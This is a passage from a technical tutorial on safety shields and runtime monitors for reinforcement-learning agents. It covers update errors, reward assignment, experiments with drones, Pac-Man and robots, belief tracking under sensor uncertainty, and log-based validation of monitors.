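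The agent also needs to see the shield's state. Suppose the tank's agent can see the water level but not how long ago the valve last moved. With 50 litres in the tank, the action "close" sometimes closes the valve and sometimes does nothing, and the agent cannot predict which. For a rule about the present state alone, such as the drone's rule against entering a cell with a building, the agent needs no extra information if its observation determines what the shield will allow.

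Many algorithms that use neural networks have no convergence proof even without a shield, so the argument does not guarantee that they converge with one. Experiments are needed to find out whether they learn well.

### A mistake in the updates

One common way of combining a shield with a neural network can make the agent learn incorrectly, even if the shield is perfect. Policy-gradient algorithms, such as PPO, adjust the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and the size of each adjustment depends on how likely the action already was. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* describes a problem with shields that reject unsafe proposals and make the agent draw again until it proposes a safe action. The agent's actions then follow a policy that excludes unsafe actions, but the algorithm calculates its updates from the original policy, which includes them.

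Suppose an agent proposes two safe actions, A and B, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and an unsafe action with a probability of 0.6. After the monitor rejects the unsafe proposals, the agent carries out A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. A earns 1 point and B earns 1.1, so the agent should shift towards B.

The network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the average change in the score of action a is proportional to

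π⁺(a) × reward(a) − π(a) × average reward,

where π is the probability of proposing the action, π⁺ is the probability of carrying it out, and the average reward is 1.025. This raises the score of A by 0.44 and the score of B by only 0.17, so A gains on B although it pays less. If the algorithm uses π⁺ in both places, the changes are −0.019 for A and +0.019 for B, which is the right direction.

Subtracting the average from each reward would remove the error in this example, but in practice an algorithm can only estimate the average. A more reliable solution is a masked algorithm, which removes the forbidden actions before calculating the probabilities. The drone experiments below used the masked version of PPO.

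### Which action earns the reward

A post-shield raises a further question about learning. Suppose a warehouse robot proposes to enter an aisle where a forklift is coming, the shield makes it wait instead, and the robot receives −1 for the lost time. The agent should record −1 as the result of waiting, because that is what it did. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a careless design can break this link between actions and rewards. The designers still have to decide what the agent should learn about entering the aisle, and Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options:

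| | Punish the rejected action | Credit the rejected action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward recorded for "enter" | a penalty, such as −10 | −1, the same as for "wait" |
| What the agent learns | entering is worse than waiting | entering is as good as waiting |
| If somebody removes the shield | the robot probably waits | the robot may enter |

Crediting the proposed action does no harm while the shield is on, because the shield turns "enter" into "wait". Both proposals then have the same result, so the agent may learn to propose entering every time, which would send the robot into the forklift if the shield were removed.

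Punishing the agent for unsafe proposals gives it a reason to propose waiting. In principle, the agent loses no reward, since it can always avoid the penalty by proposing the shield's replacement action. But it learns only about the unsafe actions it has proposed, and a neural network may generalise badly from them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, whether or not the agent is punished.

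Pre-shields can leave a similar gap in the agent's knowledge. An agent that can never enter the aisle never updates its estimate of the value of entering. If all estimates start at 0 and the agent learns that waiting is worth −3, the estimate for entering is still 0, so entering looks like the best choice as soon as the restriction is lifted.

Post-shields can also take a ranked list of proposed actions. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the agent can update its estimates for several actions in one step. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent. Only the agent that listed three actions and received no punishments found the best route, while the others settled on worse ones. Punishment can therefore reduce reward in practice, even though an agent with unlimited training should be able to avoid the loss.

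### What the drones learned

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two experiments with delivery drones, one for each kind of model. In the first, a worst-case shield protected the drone from the hostile second drone. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each collision and a small penalty for each step. Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided, and it learned to deliver the package much faster than the unshielded agent.

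The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the second drone and ended up earning about the same reward as the shielded agent. Avoiding collisions was the hard part of this task, and the shield handled this from the start, which made training faster and safer.

In the second experiment, which involved wind, the model affected the final policy as well. A threshold of zero forced the agent to take the long way round a building, whereas thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent let it fly between the buildings. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but the two agents allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than the others, including the unshielded agent.

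A likely reason is that crashes reduce the agent's reward in this task. The shields with thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent mostly removed routes that were poor choices anyway, so the agent had fewer options to explore. The zero threshold also removed the routes with the best balance of speed and risk.

Pranger and Könighofer found a larger difference in 2026. In one of their grids, an agent has to reach a goal without being caught by another figure. The figure follows a fixed patrol route, but the shield treats it as an opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal without being caught, whereas the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the figure and its reward stayed low. In their lava grid, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, so a good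 average reward did not mean it was safe.

### Earlier results

The first experiments with shielded learning agents had already found that the benefit depends on the task. In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues tested worst-case shields in four settings:

- In a 9 × 9 grid with bombs, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward. A shielded agent did, and it learned faster.
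- A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall while learning to drive around a block. An unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.
- In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out but did not change its score.

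Jansen and colleagues followed in 2018 with probabilistic shields for Pac-Man. Pac-Man earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for being caught. These are averages over 300 training games, with the win rate as the share of games in which Pac-Man cleared the maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
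|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one ghost, the shield turned a player that almost always lost into one that usually won. With four ghosts, it could not make Pac-Man win, because its 10-step horizon was too short to keep him from being surrounded, but it did help him survive longer. In the largest maze, nearly every game ended with Pac-Man being caught and losing 500 points, so he must have first gained about 840 points with the shield and about 370 without it.

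The simple agents in these games received little more information than the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was about to catch them, so the shield did nearly all the planning. A more capable agent might gain less from the same shield.

In the warehouse, the win rate rose from 0.16 without a shield to 0.31 with shields at two busy crossings, 0.59 with four and 0.71 with eight. The average score rose from −186 to 420.

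### Why a shield can speed up learning or slow it down

An agent that crashes early learns little about the states it would have reached later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in six grid tasks with rare rewards, where the agents could observe only part of the state. In the Obstacle task, an unshielded agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. The shielded agent therefore had rewards to learn from much sooner.

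Training without a shield can even make an agent too cautious. In a task called Avoid, the agent had to reach a goal without meeting another robot. The unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the robot could not reach instead of moving towards the goal. It scored about −100, while the best policy would have scored 991.

A shield doesn't guide the agent towards the reward. In a task called Evade, an agent that moved at random reached the goal about 1 per cent of the time without a shield and 8 per cent with one, so even the shielded agent needed many attempts before it received any reward. Its final reward was also barely higher than the unshielded agent's, because the shield mostly blocked actions that were very unlikely to cause a collision, and the unshielded agent usually took them safely. This shield used no probabilities, so it could not distinguish such actions from more dangerous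 ones.

Blocking can slow learning in other tasks. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that unsafe states may help an agent understand its task, and that a strict shield may keep it from finding the best policy. Post-shields are especially likely to slow exploration, because the agent keeps proposing new actions but carries out the same few replacements. Replacing the proposed action with a similar one, or with the agent's own second choice, reduces this problem.

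A shield can be so strict that training makes little difference. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two shields for teams of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. The stricter shield restricted movement so severely that trained agents did only slightly better than agents choosing at random under the same shield. Agents reached their targets much more successfully under the more lenient shield, whether they had trained with it or received it only afterwards, so the shield's strictness mattered more here than when it was added.

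*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a post-shield added to a robot only after training may force it into safe but inefficient behaviour in dangerous situations. For example, if the shield blocks a narrow gap that an agent learned to fly through, the agent has not learned the best way around. If it trains under the shield, it can look for the best remaining route.

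A shield with a poor model can make an agent less safe than no shield. In a racing game from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, a car has to stay off the grass. The shield had perfect sensor data on where the grass was, but did not account for how far the car would slide before it could turn or stop. Agents under this shield left the track 18 per cent more often than unshielded agents. The researchers argue that an agent with such incomplete safety information must sometimes act a little unsafely to learn. When the shield occasionally let any action through, the agents committed 37.8 per cent fewer violations than unshielded ones.

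### Making risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* proposes a shield that multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) ÷ P(safe),

where P(safe) is the average safety of the agent's original policy in that state.

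In the paper's main example, a car's camera reports an obstacle ahead with a probability of 0.8. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with a probability of 0.9, so accelerating is safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The agent wants to accelerate with a probability of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose all its other actions are completely safe:

| | Before shielding | After shielding |
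|---|---|---|
| Probability of accelerating | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.28 ÷ 0.64 = 0.22 |
| Probability of another action | 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.64 = 0.78 |
| Overall probability of safety | 0.64 | 0.84 |

A shield with a 5 per cent threshold would forbid accelerating. The probabilistic logic shield still allows it 22 per cent of the time, which leaves a 16 per cent chance of a crash. This reweighting provably never makes a policy less safe in any state, but it puts no fixed limit on the risk. If every action is either completely safe or completely unsafe, the method works like an ordinary shield and removes the unsafe actions.

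The reweighting shield can also use uncertain sensor readings directly. A conventional shield in the experiments had to round each reading to yes or no, so it treated a 60 per cent chance of fire as a fire and a 40 per cent chance as no fire. The reweighting shield treats a direction with a 40 per cent chance of fire as safer than one with a 60 per cent chance, but still risky.

Because the formula is smooth, the learning algorithm can calculate how a small change in the network affects π⁺ and improve π⁺ directly, which avoids the mismatch between π and π⁺ described earlier. With perfect safety information, the method converges to an optimal policy. The algorithm also adds a penalty for unsafe policies, −log P(safe), calculated after shielding. Since the shield's model estimates the safety of every action, the agent can learn that accelerating is dangerous without trying it.

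The team trained agents on two grid games and the racing game for 600,000 steps each. With perfect sensors, the new method led to 50.2 per cent fewer violations than unshielded PPO and 25.7 per cent fewer than the conventional shield, with slightly more reward than either. The reductions were similar with noisy sensors. Combining the reweighting and the penalty worked better than using either alone.

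Most of these shields used a one-step lookahead. In a Pac-Man game, increasing the lookahead from one step to three reduced the normalised violation count from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the return from 0.81 to 0.86. A single evaluation took 0.66 seconds at three steps and 27 seconds at four, and the team gave no learning results for four steps. The recursion for minimal risk can cover many more steps but, unlike this method, requires a full model of how states follow one another.

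### Switching the shield off

Designers may want to remove a shield after training because it is too strict, uses too much computing time or complicates the analysis of the finished agent. Carr and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. They trained agents under a shield for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Each episode could contain at most one violation. These are averages over the six tasks:

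| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

After suddenly losing the shield, the agents violated the rule in about 47 per cent of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. Agents that never had a shield violated it in 63 per cent of all 5,000. During the 1,000 shielded episodes, the agents had learned useful routes to their goals but not enough about the dangers along the way.

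During gradual removal, the agent occasionally took an action that the shield would have blocked and received the penalty. It could learn from these few mistakes while the shield still prevented most others. This remaining protection partly explains the low count of mistakes during training, but the count after learning was also about a hundredth of that for sudden removal. After gradual removal, agents earned about as much reward as those that kept their shields.

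With this method, the agent still needs some violations to learn from, and a few more happened after learning. Carr and colleagues recommend the method for cases where a violation is unfortunate but not critical. That might include a drone that risks clipping a hedge, but not one that flies near people.

### Training with a filter and a penalty

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent to act safely without its shield. During training, the shield corrected unsafe actions and the agent was penalised for proposing them. The shield uses a control barrier function, h, which measures how far a robot is from danger. For a robot near an obstacle, h could be the distance between them. The shield then limits the robot's approach speed to α × h, where α is a constant. If α is 1 per second and the robot is half a metre away, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and it falls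 as the robot gets closer.

If the agent proposes a faster approach, the filter substitutes the closest velocity within the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes such filters as keeping a system safe while changing its actions as little as possible. They work like a post-shield for continuous movements. The model here has no opponent or probabilities, since each velocity has exactly one outcome.

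The penalty for a rejected action grows with the difference between the proposed and the corrected velocity, so the agent learns both that its proposal was unsafe and how far it was from a safe one.

The team trained agents to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles and tested them in 1,000 new layouts. The success rates separate the effect of the filter from that of the penalty:

| Used during training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
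|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with the filter alone became so dependent on it that it did worse with the filter off than an agent that had never had one. Adding the penalty prevented most of this loss.

The penalty alone worked almost as well in the final test, so it probably accounts for most of the safe behaviour the agent retained. The filter helped mainly during training, when both agents that used it learned quickly and avoided violations. Its contribution to the final policy was clearer when the team added random disturbances to the robot's movement in training. The agent trained with both the filter and the penalty then succeeded in 91.7 per cent of layouts when tested without the filter, compared with 87.6 per cent for the agent trained with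 the penalty alone.

Even the best-trained agent failed in 7.3 per cent of layouts without the filter, about seven times as often as with it. Yang and colleagues accept this drawback for humanoid robots because a filter would have to work with noisy sensor data and limited computing power. They transferred policies trained with both the filter and the penalty to a Unitree G1 robot and ran it without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a robot trained without the method caught its feet and stumbled. The team gives no success rate for the physical robot, so its failure rate is unknown.

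## Running the monitor and checking that it works

Most of the shields described so far look up the current state in a table of allowed actions. On a real machine, sensors miss objects and part of the surroundings is out of sight, so the monitor must estimate the state from imperfect readings. Designers then have to check this estimate as well as the environment model and the shield's decisions.

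### A vehicle in the blind spot

Suppose a self-driving car is about to change lanes, and there is a 10 per cent chance that another vehicle is in its blind spot. A sensor detects such a vehicle 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when the blind spot is empty. The sensor has just detected no vehicle.

One way to handle the uncertainty, used in the 2023 shield of Carr and colleagues, is to keep a list of all the states the car could be in. After each action and sensor reading, a program updates the list to include every state that the action could have led to from a state on the old list and that could have produced the new reading. The program needs to know which transitions and readings are possible, but not how probable they are. Because the sensor sometimes misses a vehicle, "vehicle present" stays on the list after a "no vehicle" reading, and the shield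 blocks the lane change. More "no vehicle" readings would not help, since each could also be a miss.

The alternative is to track a belief, which gives each state a probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a vehicle is present after the sensor has detected nothing is

0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.01 ÷ 0.865 ≈ 1.2 per cent.

If changing lanes causes a crash whenever a vehicle is there, the action has a 1.2 per cent risk, so a shield with a 5 per cent threshold allows it. A detection would have raised the probability of a vehicle being there to 67 per cent.

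Before the next reading, the program has to account for movement. If a vehicle has a 3 per cent chance of entering an empty blind spot each second and a 20 per cent chance of leaving an occupied one, the probability that the blind spot is occupied rises from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent. A second reading without a detection then lowers it to 0.4 per cent. This calculation assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. If mud on the sensor makes it miss the same vehicle every time, the second reading adds almost no information.

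The list approach is hard to use with large models, because even a model with 20 states has about a million possible lists. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) therefore divide the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a map, and compute a shield for each. Their shields cover environments about 100 times as large as earlier methods could handle.

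Averaging the minimal risks from earlier sections over a belief can underestimate the danger. Suppose a robot in fog is one step from a fork, and a pit is equally likely to be at the end of the left or the right branch. A robot that could see the pit would avoid it, so the minimal risk is 0 in both cases and so is the average. The robot in the fog has to guess, so its real risk is 50 per cent. To avoid this error, a shield has to plan with the information the agent will have. Carr and colleagues do this by computing the winning region for whole lists of states. Their shield may then direct the agent towards better information. In the Evade task, it sometimes blocks moves towards the other robot's possible positions, and the agent scans its surroundings instead, which shortens the list.

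### When the sensor's error rates are uncertain

The blind-spot calculation used exact error rates, but designers have to estimate these from a limited number of labelled examples. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) replace each rate with a Clopper-Pearson interval, as other teams do for transition probabilities. If the sensor detects between 85 and 95 per cent of vehicles and gives false alarms between 2 and 8 per cent of the time, the worst-case probability that it has missed a vehicle is 1.8 per cent instead of 1.2. Even if the sensor detected all of 100 test vehicles, the 95 per cent interval for its miss rate would extend to 3.6 per cent.

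Scarbro and Mangal's shield keeps an upper and a lower bound on the probability of each state. It starts from an existing shield for fully visible states, and allows an action only if that shield would allow it with a high enough probability under every belief within the bounds. They found that shields based on lists of possible states could be too conservative to use. Their method was too slow for the largest models they tested. A faster version based on sampling handled larger models but lacks the original's proof of safety.

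A learning agent visits different states as its policy changes, which may change the sensor's overall accuracy but not its error rate in each true state. Error rates estimated separately for each state therefore remain valid. However, rain or a new camera can change these rates, and the intervals protect the car only if they are wide enough to include the new values.

### Hidden states and unknown choices together

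A monitor needs a probability for everything that can happen to compute a belief, but not to keep a list. Many realistic models give probabilities for some events and not for others. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft's camera has known error rates, but nobody knows the probability that the driver will cross. The monitor has to compute the highest risk that any behaviour of the driver could produce, given the camera readings so far.

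Every way the driver could behave leads to a different belief, so the monitor has to track a set of beliefs. It can discard any belief that is a weighted average of others, since the risk of an average is never higher than the highest risk among the beliefs it averages. But Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states in which 2ⁿ beliefs remain, which is more than a billion beliefs for a model with 61 states.

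A monitor can't safely discard beliefs that currently look harmless, because a later reading may make one of them the most dangerous. Rounding small probabilities to zero is also unsafe. In the blind-spot example, a monitor that rounded 1.2 per cent to zero would treat a later detection as a false alarm, unless a new vehicle could have arrived in the meantime. Junges and colleagues show that the resulting error in the risk has no upper limit.

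Their solution is to avoid storing beliefs and to compute the risk from the whole sequence of readings:

1. The program makes a copy of the model's states for each reading in the sequence, so that every state also records the time.
2. After the last reading, it adds a final step from each state to "harm", with a probability equal to that state's risk, or otherwise to "no harm".
3. Whenever a path disagrees with a reading, the program sends it back to the start.
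4. It then computes the highest probability of reaching "harm".

Sending paths back to the start has the same effect as throwing away simulated runs that do not match the readings. In the blind-spot example, a single pass reaches "harm" with probability 0.01, reaches "no harm" with 0.855 and returns to the start with 0.135, the probability of a detection. The chance of eventually reaching "harm" is therefore 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.135), again 1.2 per cent.

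The computing time of this method, called unrolling, grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of readings. The team tested both methods on 50 sequences per model and allowed one second for each reading. The table shows how many sequences each method had handled without exceeding this limit after 100 readings:

| Model | States | Tracking beliefs | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
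| Airport, simple camera model | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, camera model with its own hidden state | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
| Robot with a limited battery | 45,073 | 50 | 50 |
| Robot avoiding another robot, small grid | 1,001 | 26 | 50 |
| Robot avoiding another robot, larger grid | 2,161 | 1 | 50 |

Tracking beliefs worked well on the largest model but failed on much smaller ones, because the difficulty depends on how many states fit the readings. Unrolling uses more memory as the run gets longer. On an airport model with 41,820 states, one version of unrolling handled only 11 of the 50 sequences up to 500 readings, while a version with a different solver handled all 50.

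These methods need a model, which designers may have to learn from recorded runs. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) compared monitors that used a single estimate of each probability with monitors that used an interval. In a benchmark with two robots, the single-estimate monitors underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, mostly by a small amount, while the interval monitors almost always overestimated it. On a similar benchmark, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds to compute a risk, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the single-estimate monitor.

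Intervals did not fully protect against missing variables. When the team left some state variables out of a model of the board game snakes and ladders, the interval monitor also underestimated the risk for many sequences. Designers therefore have to compare even a cautious model with what really happens.

### Comparing the model with the logs

For these comparisons, the system has to log the raw sensor data, the state the monitor derived from them, the action the agent proposed and the action it carried out. It should also log the computed risk of each action and whether the shield used its fallback.

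Before the shield controls anything, the designers can replay old logs through the monitor. For each step, a program checks whether the model allows the recorded transition. If it doesn't, either the model lacks an outcome or the monitor misread the state.

The same check should run during operation and raise an alarm, like the second monitor that Georgescu and colleagues use to pause the agent. With hidden state, the alarm should go off when no state on the list could have produced the latest reading. The formulas of Junges and colleagues then set every probability in the belief to zero, so a program that followed them without an alarm would compute a risk of zero when the model failed.

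The next check compares the model's probabilities with the frequencies in the log. Suppose the model gives a slip probability of 2 per cent, and the robot has slipped 140 times in 5,000 steps. The model predicts about 100 slips. If it were correct, fewer than one log in 1,000 would contain 140 or more, so the 2 per cent figure is probably too low. A designer who checks 1,000 transitions needs a strict threshold, because a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would flag about 50 of them even if the model were perfect.

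Beliefs can be checked in a similar way if the truth later becomes known, for example from a second camera. In 10,000 cases where the monitor gave a probability of 1.2 per cent, a vehicle should have been present in about 120. The computed risk of an action is harder to check because it is based on the agent acting as safely as possible afterwards. A fair test therefore takes the action in a simulator and then follows the safest policy.

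### Counting interventions and fallbacks

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide states into four classes, which also make useful categories for a log:

- In a *safe* state, every action meets the threshold.
- In a *critical* state, some actions meet it and others do not.
- In a *dangerous* state, no action meets it, but no violation has happened yet.
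- In an *unsafe* state, the agent has already violated the rule.

The shield blocks actions in critical states and uses its fallback in dangerous ones. The number of fallbacks matters more for safety than the number of blocked actions, because the threshold does not limit the risk of a fallback action. If an agent whose shield has a 5 per cent threshold spends a fifth of its time in dangerous states, the designers cannot claim a 5 per cent limit for those steps.

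A log without interventions is also worth investigating. The agent may have learned to propose only safe actions, or the shield may not be connected. Designers can tell the difference in a simulator by proposing an action that the shield should block.

### How many runs without a violation are enough

Finally, the designers can run the complete system and count violations. If 3,000 independent episodes pass without one, they can be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1 per cent, because a system with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would pass this test only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). To show a rate below 0.01 per cent, they would need about 30,000 episodes without a violation. A single violation in 3,000 episodes raises the upper limit to 0.16 per cent.

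This test covers the whole run, including risk that accumulates across decisions, which a limit on each decision does not control. It doesn't use the environment model, so it is valid even if the model is wrong. But the result applies only to the tested agent under the tested conditions. An agent that continues to learn needs new tests. Also, 3,000 steps of one long run do not count as 3,000 independent episodes.

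Repeated testing can also mislead. If the designers change and retest the system after each failure, but the true rate stays at 0.1 per cent, the probability that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64 per cent. A version that passes after many failures should get a second, larger test.

When the designers accept some risk, the system can pass with violations. If they allow a 5 per cent chance of violation per episode, 120 violations in 3,000 episodes are acceptable, because the upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 4.6 per cent.

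### Finding the cause of a failure

A high violation rate does not reveal which part of the system is at fault, but the logs often do:

| Fault | Typical signs in the logs | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | transitions that the model excludes, or a violation right after a state with almost no computed risk | compare the monitor's state with the raw sensor data |
| Optimistic probability | every transition is possible, but the harmful ones are more common than predicted | recompute the risks with the observed frequencies |
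| Horizon too short | frequencies match the model, but allowed actions lead to dangerous states, then to fallbacks and violations | recompute the risk of the earlier actions with a longer horizon |
| Shield blocks nearly everything | few violations, many interventions, low reward and runs that end at the time limit | replay a route that is known to be safe |

A wrong label can be hard to recognise because the rest of the log looks normal. For example, if a program rounds a robot's position to the wrong side of a wall, the shield correctly applies the rules for that wrong position, and the logged risks look low until the robot falls.

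Optimistic probabilities and short horizons both lead to violations after actions with a low computed risk, but the timing differs. If a slip probability is too low, an accident may immediately follow the action whose risk was underestimated. If the horizon is too short, the agent typically makes several allowed moves into a trap, such as a corridor with a ghost at each end, and the computed risk rises only when it is too late to turn back.

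If a shield is much too strict but has a fallback, the agent may keep moving and the shield may seem to work, even though every entry in the log is a fallback.

### Tools for building and running a shield

Designers can calculate risks with Storm, an open-source C++ program that computes probabilities in models such as MDPs. TEMPEST extends Storm to produce shields, and Pranger and Könighofer know of no other available tool that does this for probabilistic environments. Until 2026, TEMPEST users had to read its output tables into their learning software by hand. TempestPy now connects TEMPEST to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement-learning environments.

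The user supplies a model in the PRISM modelling language and a rule, such as the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The library computes all the risks once, before training. The user then sets a threshold and chooses a pre-shield or post-shield wrapper, which is code around the environment that applies the shield.

The user must also write a translation function that turns each observation into a state of the model. This function is an obvious potential source of wrong labels. It must give every variable a definite value, so it cannot report a 1.2 per cent chance that a vehicle is present. If it reports "no vehicle" whenever the sensor detects nothing, the shield treats the blind spot as certainly empty.

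For experiments, Pranger and Könighofer provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid environments with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat and other moving figures. The software generates the PRISM model directly from the environment, so the two match and need no translation function. For other environments, users have to build the model themselves. The library also doesn't run the checks on the logs, so users have to do that too.

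### Explaining a blocked action

A shield's table of allowed actions may have hundreds of thousands of entries, too many for a person to review. Rieder and colleagues turn it into small decision trees, which lead the reader to a conclusion through a series of simple questions. Their explanations have three levels. In one example, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the shield has forbidden the vehicle to keep its speed:

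1. The first tree explains how serious the situation is. The state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. The second tree explains which actions the shield allows. Only braking is safe because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. The third tree shows what could happen after the blocked action. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and even braking from there leads to a collision within two more steps.

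In a probabilistic model, the third tree lists the most likely paths to a violation until their total probability exceeds the threshold. For example, on a frozen lake with a threshold of 7.5 per cent, the probabilities of the paths after a blocked move north add up to 8 per cent. A reviewer can follow each path and judge whether it is realistic, which may expose a mistake in the model.

The first two trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly. For a three-lane motorway with variable speeds, the shield's table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The first-level tree had 57 nodes, and the second-level trees averaged 45. The trees are small partly because designers can supply helpful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole or vehicle. Learning a tree for the motorway took about 1 to 17 seconds.

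The explanations describe the shield's reasoning within its model. If the sensor has missed a vehicle, the first tree may classify the state as safe and give a clear but false reason. Rieder and colleagues use the number of nodes to measure how understandable a tree is. They have not yet tested whether the trees help people understand a shield or find its mistakes.
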